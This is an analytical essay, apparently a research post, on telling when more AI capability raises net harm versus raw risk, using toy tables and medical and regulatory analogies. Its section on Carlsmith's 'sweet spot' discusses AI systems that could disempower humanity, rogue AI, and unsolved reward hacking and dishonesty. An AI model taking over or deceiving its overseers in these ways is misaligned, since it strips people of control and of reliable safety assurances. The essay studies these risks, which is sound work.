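# When a more capable AI becomes a worse bet: telling a reversal in net benefit from a reversal in risk

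## The two claims, and how to draw them as curves

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing software, persuading people or working for hours without supervision. Writers on AI safety often describe a capability as good at a low level and bad at a high one. That description fits two different situations. In one, every improvement adds to the risk, which at some point exceeds the benefit. In the other, improvement reduces the risk at first and increases it only later. The difference is easy to miss because both situations end badly at high levels of capability.

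Medicine has well-known examples of both. SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, are an example of the first. *Optimal dose of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, venlafaxine, and mirtazapine* (Furukawa, Cipriani and colleagues, 2019) pooled 77 trials of SSRIs and two other antidepressants, and converted every SSRI dose into the equivalent dose of fluoxetine (Prozac). Patients on 20 mg were 1.24 times as likely as patients on placebo to respond to treatment, defined as a fall of at least half in their depression score. At 40 mg the figure was only 1.27, and at higher doses it gradually fell. The likelihood of quitting because of side effects rose with dose throughout, from 1.40 times that of placebo at 20 mg to 1.94 times at 40 mg and 3.73 times at 80 mg. A higher dose becomes a worse choice because the harm keeps growing after the benefit has stopped growing.

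Vitamin A works differently. Too little damages the eyes and the lining of the airways, and too much is toxic. For someone with a deficiency, a somewhat larger intake lowers the danger to health, and only a much larger one raises it again. The danger itself falls and then rises, so we can see the reversal without weighing benefits against harms.

### Sorting technologies by their effect on risk

The difference matters most to people who want to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Differential technological development is the strategy of speeding up risk-reducing technologies and slowing down risk-increasing ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it and gave the basic argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). A technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, because many independent powers could develop it and someone would break any ban. An imperfect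 ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanorobots could wipe out humanity. People can still influence how fast different technologies arrive and, to some extent, in which order. In biotechnology, for example, they should try to have vaccines, sensors and protective gear ready before biological weapons spread.

Later writers made the sorting explicit. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, suggest delaying or halting "risk-increasing" technologies and advancing "risk-reducing" ones. This requires anticipating what a technology will do and changing its timing, and they judge that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, divides the helpful technologies by how they work. A safety technology modifies the dangerous thing itself, as electronic locks did for nuclear weapons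 in the 1960s. A defensive technology, such as a seat belt, limits the damage without changing the dangerous thing. A substitute, such as solar power, delivers the same benefit with less risk.

Sandberg also says it is easier to predict whether a technology will raise or lower risk when the risk follows from a defining feature. Physicists, for example, could foresee that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones from the difference in energy between nuclear and chemical reactions. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. It is harder for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and usually mix good with bad, and AI is among the most general-purpose technologies.

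People have disagreed about how to classify AI since the strategy got its name. Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth promoting. He granted that it has "its own dangers", but argued that humanity would have to face them eventually anyway, and that an early superintelligence would help with other threats, especially nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as an example of the strategy. He also sees a gap in Bostrom's argument, because superintelligence would make the situation worse if it helped nanotechnological weapons more than the defenses. Yet he finds it plausible that superintelligence will prove essential for defense, as do some of the people building it. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Jakub Pachocki,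 the chief scientist of OpenAI, calls the need for defenses against other AI the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He also warns against using that need as an excuse for recklessness.

Nielsen lists five more technologies that informed people sort in opposite ways, among them missile shields and brain-computer interfaces. A missile shield protects a country, but it also gives that country less to fear from striking first. Such examples make him question whether the category is defined well enough to be useful. His cases depend mostly on who holds a technology and what they want it for. A capability can also be hard to sort for the simpler reason that the right answer depends on how much of it there is.

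Existing proposals for AI deal with this only in part. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies the strategy to individual AI capabilities. It proposes limiting dangerous ones, such as automated AI research, permitting generally beneficial ones, such as cancer screening, and encouraging those that help society handle the other risks, such as forecasting. It classifies each capability as a whole, whether a system is mediocre or superhuman at it. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, on access to AI tools for cybersecurity, does distinguish between levels of capability. Its recommended policies range from promoting access to denying it by default, and become more restrictive as the tools become more powerful. This suits a risk that keeps rising with capability, but doesn't allow for a range in which the more powerful tool is also safer.

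### What goes on the axes

The horizontal axis shows the capability level, c, which is how well an AI system can do a given kind of task. It is measured on a stated scale, such as a test score or the length of the tasks that the system can finish. Safeguards and use stay fixed along the axis unless otherwise noted.

Risk, R(c), goes on the vertical axis. It is expected harm, which is the probability of each harm times its size, added up over all the harms being counted. A 10% chance of a harm of size 20 and a 1% chance of a harm of size 500 make a risk of 2 + 5 = 7. Risk and capability need separate axes because capability alone does not determine risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk and "not risks in themselves". The amount of harm also depends on who is attacking and how vulnerable their targets are.

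Economists have drawn a similar curve for civilization as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time as a function δ(A), where A is civilization's technology level. In their simplest model, a temporary burst of faster progress lowers the total risk over time or leaves it unchanged, even if the curve is rising, because civilization spends less time at each dangerous level. R(c) only compares systems of different ability in the same use, and does not specify how quickly anyone moves from one to the next.

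Their model also shows why the clause about fixed safeguards is necessary. In a second version, the hazard depends on both technology and how much consumption society gives up for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the hazard can increase with technology under any fixed policy and still fall in practice, because a richer society chooses to spend more on safety. Someone who looked only at the historical record would see danger falling as technology advanced and might wrongly credit the technology. Similarly, if a developer releases a more capable AI model together with better filters, it is easy to credit the model for a drop in incidents that could be entirely due to the filters.

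The last ingredient is benefit, B(c), and a way to set it against risk. Net value is benefit minus weighted risk:

N(c) = B(c) − λR(c)

The harm weight, λ, is the number of units of benefit needed to offset one unit of expected harm. With λ = 3, for example, three units of benefit offset one unit of harm. Experiments can't determine the right λ, because it reflects how much someone minds harm compared with forgone benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which argues for setting explicit limits on the risk from advanced models, lists "thorny normative trade-offs" of this kind among the main objections to its own proposal.

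In a net-benefit reversal, risk rises at every level of capability while benefit levels off, so only net value turns from rising to falling. The antidepressant is an example, and its curves show a hump in N above an R that only rises. In a risk reversal, as with the vitamin, risk itself falls as the capability improves, reaches a minimum and then rises, which appears as a dip in R. Both names are descriptive labels, not established terms. The dip in R doesn't depend on the benefit curve or the harm weight, so two people who disagree about both can still agree on whether it exists.

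Each kind of reversal has a turning point, the capability level at which a little more capability stops helping and starts hurting. The turning point is the top of the hump for net value and the bottom of the dip for risk.

### Case A: risk rises throughout

Two worked cases make the difference concrete. They use invented numbers, simple enough to check by hand, and describe no real AI system.

In case A, the benefit is 20c − 2c² up to level 5 and stays at 50 after that. Each improvement up to level 5 adds less benefit than the one before, and improvements beyond level 5 add none. Risk is c², which starts at zero and rises more steeply as c grows.

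| Capability level | Benefit | Risk | Net value, λ = 1 | Net value, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 17 | 15 |
| 2 | 32 | 4 | 28 | 20 |
| 3 | 42 | 9 | 33 | 15 |
| 4 | 48 | 16 | 32 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | −25 |
| 6 | 50 | 36 | 14 | −58 |
| 7 | 50 | 49 | 1 | −97 |
| 8 | 50 | 64 | −14 | −142 |

The risk column never goes down. Both net-value columns go up and then down, but they peak in different places. To find the peaks exactly, compare what a small improvement adds on each side. At level c the benefit is growing at a rate of 20 − 4c and the risk at a rate of 2c. Net value stops rising where the extra benefit just equals the weighted extra risk:

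20 − 4c = λ · 2c, which gives c = 10 / (2 + λ)

The peak is at 3.3 with λ = 1, at 2 with λ = 3, and at 0.5 with λ = 18. For someone who hardly minds harm, it is close to 5, where the benefit runs out. All of these people could agree on every fact about the same system. So when two experts disagree about the level at which a capability of this kind "becomes dangerous", they may only be disagreeing about λ, the weight they give to harm.

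The word "dangerous" is also misleading here because the risk rises both before and after levels 2 and 3.3, and nothing special happens to it at either level. The change is in the benefit, which no longer grows fast enough to offset the risk.

### Case B: risk falls first

In case B, risk is 36/(1+c) + c². The c² term is the same as in case A and stands for capability-enabled harms, such as effective misuse or loss of control, which need a capable system. The new term, 36/(1+c), stands for competence failures, the harms that happen because a system is not good enough at its task. It shrinks as the system improves. Risk is so high at level 0 because use stays fixed along the axis, so people there rely on a system that cannot do the job.

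| Capability level | Competence failures, 36/(1+c) | Capability-enabled harms, c² | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 16 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 36 | 41.1 |

The first improvement, from level 0 to level 1, removes 18 units of competence failures and adds only one unit of capability-enabled harm. At level 2, competence failures are shrinking at a rate of 36/(1+c)² = 36/9 = 4 and capability-enabled harms are growing at the same rate, 2c = 4, so risk is at its minimum of 16. After that, harms grow faster than failures shrink, and at about level 5.5 risk is back at its starting value of 36.

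A capability can prevent harm from other sources. This averted harm could produce the same dip, but it can be counted either as a benefit or as a reduction in risk. Case B excludes it and counts only harm that the system itself causes or makes possible.

One set of estimates for real systems has something like this shape in places. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates expected yearly dollar losses from a range of cyberattack scenarios. Each scenario has three versions: attackers without AI, attackers with the AI of the time, and attackers with much more capable, "saturated" AI. Losses rose from the second version to the third. From the first to the second, they rose in nearly all the scenarios but fell in one espionage scenario and one ransomware scenario, so in those two the estimated risk fell and then rose. The estimates rest on the judgment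 of human experts and of experts simulated by language models, so a small dip could easily be noise. Even if the dip is real, three points are too few to show where the curve turns.

If risk falls before it rises, developers may also need to set a minimum level of capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that developers decide how much risk is acceptable and use the answer to help set limits on capability, because risk itself is extremely hard to estimate. Suppose a developer will accept a risk of up to 20. In case A, capability must stay below about 4.5. In case B, the risk is below 20 only between levels 0.9 and 3.5, so the developer needs a minimum as well as a maximum. A rule that set only a maximum would allow systems below 0.9, which are too incompetent to be safe in that use.

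### One capability, both reversals

Case B has no benefit curve, so we can use the one from case A. Net value is then the benefit from the first table minus λ times the risk from the second. It peaks at about 3.6 when λ = 1 and at about 2.8 when λ = 3. The minimum of the risk stays at 2 because the risk curve doesn't depend on λ.

This capability therefore shows both reversals, at different levels. Up to level 2, improvement lowers the risk and raises the benefit. Between 2 and 3.6 (for someone with λ = 1), improvement makes the system more dangerous but is still worth having. Past 3.6, further improvement is no longer worth the added risk. An engineer whose job is to minimize harm would stop at 2, and a minister weighing harm against benefit would go on to 3.6. If each of them calls their own stopping point "the level where the capability turns bad", they will argue even though they agree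 on how risk and benefit change with capability.

The peak in net value would come after the minimum in risk even with other numbers, as long as the benefit is still growing at that minimum, as it is here. A tiny improvement at that point leaves the risk almost unchanged but adds benefit, so it raises net value whatever the harm weight λ. In case B, a very large λ pulls the peak down toward 2 but never past it, while in case A it pulls the peak almost to zero. In practice, someone who cares only about avoiding harm would oppose every improvement in case A but welcome the first ones in case B.

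### "Changes sign" can mean two things

People often say that the effect of a capability "changes sign" at some level, which could refer to either of two levels. One is the turning point, where the effect of a small further increase in capability reverses. The other is the break-even level, where the total effect is back to what it was with no capability at all.

In case A with λ = 1, net value peaks at level 3.3 and falls to break-even at 7.1. With λ = 3, it peaks at 2 and falls to break-even at 4. For someone with λ = 1, each further improvement to a system at level 5 lowers its net value, so that person has a good reason to stop improving it. Scrapping it would be a mistake, though, because it is still worth 25 units more than having no system. In case B, risk is lowest at level 2 and returns to its level-0 value at 5.5. A system at level 4 carries more risk than one at level 2 but much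 less than one at level 0.

The antidepressant trials give a real example of both points. Furukawa and colleagues also counted the patients who quit for any reason, including side effects and lack of benefit. Compared with placebo, the relative risk of quitting falls to 0.87 at 30 mg, then rises to 0.91 at 40 mg and 1.04 at 60 mg. The turning point is near 30 mg, and the break-even level is between 40 and 60 mg. The break-even level is only approximate, because the 95% confidence interval at 60 mg runs from 0.90 to 1.21. A doctor who hears only that the effect "changes sign with the dose" cannot tell whether 40 mg is worse than 30 mg or worse than no drug.

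The phrase is more confusing when a curve does not start at zero. In case B with the benefits of case A and λ = 1, net value is −36 at level 0. It rises through zero just above level 1, peaks at 3.6, falls through zero at about 6.7 and returns to −36 at about 9.1. Only the last of these is the break-even level. The zero crossings mark where using the system becomes better or worse than not using it, if not using it means no benefit and no risk.

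With a harm weight of λ = 3, net value is negative at every level. It rises from −108 at level 0 to a peak of about −12 near level 2.8, then falls, returning to its level 0 value at about 6.9. Someone who weighs harm this way would prefer that nobody use the system at any level. If people are going to use it anyway, the same person should want it to improve until it reaches about level 2.8.

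## Deciding what counts as risk and what counts as benefit

Case B left out averted harm, the harm from other sources that a capability prevents. Including it can change which kind of reversal an assessor finds. Sodium nitrite, a preservative in cured meat, is a simple example. It can cause cancer, but it also protects against botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) discusses it in connection with government regulation. Two assessors can agree on every fact about nitrite and still reach different conclusions about its risk. One who counts only the harm that nitrite itself does will find that every extra dose adds to the risk, and will treat the protection as a benefit. One who counts everything that could make the meat dangerous may find that a small dose lowers the risk and a large one raises it.

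### One set of facts, two ledgers

Suppose that the only benefit of an AI capability is averted harm, A(c). A system that finds security holes before criminals do, or one that talks people out of false beliefs, might come close to this. An assessor can record A(c) in two ways. In the benefit ledger it counts as a benefit, so with a harm weight of 1 the net value is

N(c) = A(c) − R(c)

The total-risk ledger starts from R₀, the harm from other sources that people would face without the system. It then adds the harm that the system causes and subtracts the harm that it averts:

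T(c) = R₀ + R(c) − A(c) = R₀ − N(c)

R₀ is the same at every level, so the total-risk curve is the net-value curve turned upside down and shifted vertically. Total risk is lowest where net value is highest. The table uses the numbers from case A, treats the whole benefit as averted harm and sets R₀ at 60.

| Capability level | Harm averted | Harm caused | Net value (benefit ledger) | Total risk (total-risk ledger) |
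|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 17 | 43 |
| 2 | 32 | 4 | 28 | 32 |
| 3 | 42 | 9 | 33 | 27 |
| 4 | 48 | 16 | 32 | 28 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| 6 | 50 | 36 | 14 | 46 |
| 7 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 59 |
| 8 | 50 | 64 | −14 | 74 |

This is a net-benefit reversal in the benefit ledger, as in case A, and a risk reversal in the total-risk ledger. The turning point (3.3) and break-even level (7.1) are the same in both ledgers.

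The two ledgers give different best levels when the harm weight λ is not 1. With λ = 3, net value in the benefit ledger peaks at level 2, as it did in case A. In the total-risk ledger, the weight also applies to averted harm, so the best level stays at 3.3 whatever the weight. The results differ because λ = 3 in the benefit ledger makes a harm the system causes three times as bad as an equal harm it prevents. Some people believe that, but an assessor should decide it openly and not through the choice of ledger.

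Regulators have dealt with such cases, known as risk–risk tradeoffs, for decades. *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), by the policy analyst John Graham and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, uses "target risk" for the danger that a measure aims to reduce and "countervailing risks" for the dangers that it creates. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), Wiener compares countervailing risks to the injuries that medical care causes. He argues that regulators should maximize the target risk they remove minus the countervailing risk they add, which is A(c) − R(c), rather than follow "do no harm" or ignore side effects.

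Courts have even had to rule on which effects a regulator should count. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its limits on ground-level ozone, which damages the lungs. Ozone also screens out ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts, and opponents of the new limits argued that the agency had ignored this. The EPA replied that the law required it to consider only the harmful effects of a pollutant. As Rascoff and Revesz recount, a federal appeals court found it "bizarre" to look at "only one half of a substance's health effects". The EPA then studied the extra harm from ultraviolet light and concluded that it was negligible beside the gains from cleaner air. Counting both effects led to the same answer in this case, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

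Rascoff and Revesz worry more about the opposite omission. They argue that analysts of risk tradeoffs look for a regulation's harmful side effects and overlook the helpful ones. For example, stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars were meant to clean the air but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Someone assessing an AI capability could make either mistake.

### The other choices behind a risk curve

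Whether to count averted harm as a reduction in risk or as a benefit is only one of the decisions. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, regulators and companies need to decide which type of risk they mean before they can ask how much of it is acceptable.

Some assessors count all harms, while others count only catastrophes. Those who count all harms argue that frequent small ones add up, and that expected harm already weights a catastrophe by its size. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues for treating existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential, as a separate kind. People can recover from most other failures, so at some point a system is reliable enough, but making a permanent failure less likely remains valuable however unlikely it already is. In the paper's simple model, cutting the yearly chance of such a catastrophe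 to a tenth makes civilization last ten times as long on average.

The choice of which harms count as risk can change the shape of the risk curve. Suppose the competence failures in case B are all ordinary accidents and the capability-enabled harms are all catastrophes. An assessor who counts both finds that risk is lowest at level 2, but one who counts only catastrophes finds that risk is c², which rises from the start.

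Leaving out a kind of failure can have the same effect. For example, one of Anthropic's threat models excludes honest mistakes. A narrow scope is useful when different failures need different defenses, since a team looking for sabotage learns little from a count of honest mistakes. But if honest mistakes are the harms that shrink as systems improve, a risk estimate that excludes them leaves out that decline.

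An assessor also needs a baseline. In case B, a level 4 system looks dangerous compared with a level 2 system that people might already be using, but safe compared with level 0 or with a level 5 system that a rival might supply instead. Comparing it with level 0 helps someone decide whether to use AI for the job at all, and comparing it with level 2 helps them decide whether to upgrade. Neither baseline moves the turning point, because a fixed baseline subtracts the same number at every level. A rival's system is a less reliable baseline, because a developer can justify almost anything by pointing to something worse, and because the rival may respond to a release by moving faster.

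Wiener gives an example of how easily people get the baseline wrong. Cleaning up a toxic waste site exposes workers to injury, but the cleanup adds only the difference between that risk and the risk of the work they would otherwise be doing.

Hendrycks and Mazeika applied similar reasoning to safety research in 2022. A model can score better on a safety test because someone made it safer specifically or because it became more capable in general. They called gains in general capability that are a side effect of safety work "capabilities externalities". One of their examples is anomaly detection, the ability to notice unusual inputs. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it anyway, so a method that improves accuracy and detection along the usual trend makes a model no safer than it would have been by default. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought that general capability could either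 help or harm safety, and asked researchers to measure how their methods affect both safety and general capability in order to demonstrate a reduction in total risk. To demonstrate that, researchers would also need to know how much the added capability raises or lowers risk, which R(c) is supposed to describe.

Finally, R(c) adds up harms across people, which assumes that preventing harm to one person can make up for harming another. Graham and Wiener sorted risk tradeoffs by whether the same people bear both risks and whether the harms are of the same kind. The examples here come from Wiener and from Rascoff and Revesz.

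| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: a vaccine sometimes causes the disease it is meant to prevent | Risk transfer: an airbag saves adults but kills some children |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: less ozone is better for the lungs but worse for the skin | Risk transformation: a cleanup protects residents from cancer but exposes workers to injury |

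By the mid-1990s, according to figures that Wiener quotes, passenger-side airbags in the United States had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. That is a net gain of 132 lives, but someone who objects to offsetting will answer that the children got nothing in return. This objection is easier to defend when the people at risk have not agreed to the risk or have little say. In a study of New York hospitals, injuries from medical care were more common among the elderly, the uninsured and patients at hospitals in poor minority neighborhoods, a pattern that a total would conceal. Engineers can sometimes avoid the trade-off, as with "smart" airbags designed to protect both adults and children better.

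### Carlsmith's sweet spot

The clearest example in AI is using AI to make AI safer. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an "AI for AI safety sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI systems could radically improve humanity's ability to deal with dangerous AI but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. They could help with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They could also strengthen cybersecurity, test new systems for dangerous abilities, or help countries verify an agreement to slow AI development.

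When we measure net benefit, the risk is that these systems themselves take over, and their safety work counts as a benefit. That risk is negligible at first and then rises. Total risk also includes the harms these systems help avert, such as a takeover by later, more powerful systems. It therefore falls as the systems become useful, and rises again if the danger they pose outgrows their help.

The turning point could come after the sweet spot, in what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. If researchers have learned enough by then about shaping the systems' motives, a more capable system might still avert more harm than it adds.

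Carlsmith suggests that the sweet spot is a natural place to slow down. If people can hold AI development back only for a limited time, they gain more from pausing while AI can do large amounts of safety work. But he also sees a problem with waiting, because early restraint could give countries and companies practice that makes later restraint easier, and people have good reason to doubt anyone who plans to race until the danger is close and then slow down.

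The sweet spot, a range of capability in which AI is radically useful for safety but could not yet take over, may not exist. Carlsmith grants that AI might become capable of both at the same time, or of takeover first. He also grants that developers might pass through the range too fast to benefit, or fail to get useful safety work out of systems that are capable of it.

Carlsmith gives a partial reply in a follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He expects any AI capable of causing a loss of control could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. A rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually if it tried to build more capable systems. One commenter objected that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at seizing power than at research. Carlsmith conceded that there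 might be a range of capability in which AI can take over but can't do such research, though he doesn't consider it the central case.

Even if Carlsmith is right, his argument shows only that u is no higher than d, and a sweet spot exists only if u is lower than d. Better precautions can widen the gap by raising d. The gap is also wider if AI can make a large difference without matching the best human researchers, because u is then lower.

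There is some evidence that less capable systems can already help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked teams of AI agents to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tested them on public benchmarks and kept improving them for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, their top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

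This is averted harm at present levels of capability, but it falls far short of the radical improvement in Carlsmith's definition. The agents also had a score to aim at, which much of alignment research lacks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that this could lead AIs doing alignment research to produce convincing but wrong assurances of safety, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to judge whether the next one is safe. Many of these judgments have no clear standard of success, and human reviewers make systematic errors about them. If developers train AI on the reviewers' approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones the reviewers miss.

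The assessment can also go wrong even when every study is sound on its own terms. Suppose ten studies find a system safe, and each has a 10% chance of being mistaken. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance is one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs doing research to share more mistakes than human researchers do, because copies of a model share their weights and training data. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, but in AI safety the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. An assessor may therefore count some of the harm caused as harm averted.

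*Alignment is not solved* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that automating the engineering would let human researchers get far more done, even if research taste (judging which experiments are worth running) remains hard to automate. AI could also make up for poor taste by trying many ideas and repeating the experiments with the most interesting results. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) rejects the stronger view that AI is already aligned well enough to take over the research, because problems such as dishonesty and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the intended task) remain unsolved.

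There is good evidence that AI can help with safety work, but it is an open question whether AI will become radically helpful before it becomes radically dangerous. The objection about time seems the hardest to answer. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) warns that the kinds of AI assistance then in use at the leading companies may not speed up safety research enough while those companies race each other. A sweet spot of a few weeks would still be a dip in total risk, but it would be of little use.

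A more basic problem is that drawing the sweet spot on a single line leaves out differences between developers. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that the most capable AI one company can use safely may be too dangerous for another, and that humanity's survival depends on all the companies. Carlsmith agreed that his picture leaves out such differences and said he had chosen to keep it simple. An assessor who draws R(c) for a careful developer should therefore not assume that it holds for a careless one.

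### How the required safety effort changes

Precautions can move the end of the sweet spot, so it matters how much precaution each level of capability needs. R(c) holds safeguards fixed. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Cotton-Barratt instead fixes the acceptable level of risk and considers how much safety effort it would take to stay within it. He expresses this effort as a "safety tax", the ratio of investment in safety to investment in capability.

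Some safety problems have a lasting solution that takes few resources to apply, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Others, such as computer security, need new work whenever the technology changes. Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax usually to start low, because a weak technology can do little damage. It then climbs to a peak while researchers are still learning to make the technology safe, and later settles at a lower level. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate to bear the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives and how long it lasts. For AI, he expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

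If developers keep the tax constant at a level too low for the peak, risk rises as they approach the peak and falls once they are past it, which is the opposite of a risk reversal. This doesn't contradict case B, because a constant tax lets safety spending grow along with capability.

The tax may also be lower than it sounds. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* argues that developers could get much of the benefit by using expensive, specialized systems only for tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which make up less than 1% of the total. If 1% of tasks cost twenty times as much and the rest cost the same, the total bill rises by 19%.

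### Is the distinction only bookkeeping?

In the table at the start of this section, a net-benefit reversal and a risk reversal are the same thing under different names, because averted harm is the only benefit and the harm weight is 1. Moving one entry turns the first into the second, so perhaps neither describes anything real about the capability. Few real capabilities meet those two conditions, so this objection does not apply to most of them.

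Most of what people want from AI is something other than protection from harm. A system that saves an office worker an hour a day is valuable, but it usually makes nobody safer. Suppose that only half the benefit in case A is averted harm and the other half is income. Total risk up to level 5 is then R₀ + c² − (10c − c²), which is lowest at level 2.5. Net value with λ = 1 still peaks at level 3.3. Between those two levels, each improvement raises both income and total risk, even after counting all the harm the system averts.

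The skeptic can reply that income is a form of safety too. Richer people tend to live longer, so some economists estimate how many deaths result from each dollar of regulatory cost. Wiener calls this "riskizing costs" and argues that it confuses the problem of limited money, which forces a hospital to choose which patients to treat first, with the problem of side effects, which would injure some patients even if the hospital had unlimited money. Rascoff and Revesz disagree, and count deaths caused by lost income as one more kind of risk tradeoff. Even on their view, only the part of income that prevents death or illness counts as averted harm, and the pleasure of a holiday is still a benefit.

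Causing harm may also be worse than failing to prevent it. Many people would object to a drug that kills 30 patients and saves 31 others, even though one more person survives. Courts can also treat the two differently. Wiener notes that doctors may be more likely to be held liable for a side effect or for failing to treat, depending on the place and the kind of case. If liability falls mostly on side effects, doctors may treat too little, and if it falls mostly on failure to treat, they may injure more patients. People who think causing harm is worse need to see those harms listed separately, because the total-risk ledger would show only a net gain of one life for the drug, not the 30 deaths it caused.

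Before saying whether risk rises or falls, assessors should state which harms and failures they count, who suffers them, what the baseline is, and whether averted harm counts as a benefit or as a reduction in risk. They should count averted harm only once, because counting it as both would move the peak of net value in the table from level 3.3 to level 4. If subtracting averted harm changes the conclusion about risk, assessors should report the results with and without it. For the capability in the table, they would report that the harm it causes rises at every level, and that total risk, after subtracting the harm it averts, is lowest at level 3.3.

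## Testing whether risk itself fell before it rose

Anyone who claims that a risk fell before it rose should be able to explain why a more capable system would do less harm at first and more harm later. Without that explanation, a dip in a few risk estimates could easily be noise. The assessor can also use the explanation to decide what to measure.

### Why risk might fall and then rise

The usual explanation for risk falling before it rises combines two sources of risk. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "AI inadequacy" from "AI capabilities". The first causes competence failures, such as a self-driving car crashing because it does not recognize an object. The second makes capability-enabled harms possible, such as the development of a new biological weapon.

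Better training tends to increase the risks that come from an AI's capabilities and reduce those that come from its inadequacy. According to Gipiškis and colleagues, more training data and computing power aggravate capability risks, while poor data and imperfect training signals aggravate inadequacy risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a framework with a similar division, in which assessors look for the separate hazards that competence and incompetence create.

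The sum of a shrinking harm and a growing one is not always U-shaped. The competence failures in case B were 36, 18, 12, 9, 7.2 and 6 at levels 0 to 5. Their instantaneous rate of decline was 36 per level at level 0 and 1 per level at level 5. If capability-enabled harms grew by a steady 40 per level, total risk would rise from the beginning. If they grew by only 1 per level, it would fall all the way to level 5. The minimum lies between those levels only if the growth rate is between 1 and 36. Showing that both mechanisms exist is therefore not enough to establish a U-shape, because the shape depends on how fast each harm changes.

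It can also be hard to tell which mechanism caused a harm. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of an AI that produces falsehoods, which could be because it is good at fiction or because it is unable to tell the truth. One way to decide is to ask whether a more skilled system, used for the same purpose, would have avoided the harm. A better system would have helped a patient who got a false answer about a drug, but it would have made things worse if a propagandist had asked for a convincing lie.

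### Two mechanisms that run the other way

Some mechanisms make risk rise first and fall later. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report on three workshops that the research organization RAND held in 2017 with experts on AI and nuclear security. The participants agreed that risk is highest immediately after AI makes something new possible, such as tracking an enemy's missile launchers or advising leaders during a crisis. Errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely during this "break-in period", but later the system becomes more reliable, or people learn its limits. Eventually it makes fewer mistakes than the humans who would otherwise do the job.

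Missile tracking is another reason to expect risk to peak early. Most nuclear powers use mobile launchers because these are hard to find. A country that thinks its rival is about to find its launchers may fear losing its ability to retaliate, and may strike first or build more weapons. This can happen even if the tracking does not work. Geist and Lohn therefore suggest that a tracking capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does.

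This is expert judgment about the period up to 2040, not a measurement. It holds only if the system has time to mature before anyone has to depend on it, which is more likely if it arrives in peacetime.

Competence failures are worst at level 0 in case B, unlike in the break-in period, because case B holds use fixed. In reality, few people use a system until it is just good enough. The next table combines case B's competence failures with an invented pattern of adoption.

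| Capability level | Failures if everyone uses the system | Share of people who use it | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 100% | 9 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 100% | 7.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 100% | 6 |

Actual failures peak at level 3, although every improvement makes the system safer for each user. The early rise comes entirely from adoption. If capability-enabled harms became large at still higher levels, total risk would rise, fall and rise again.

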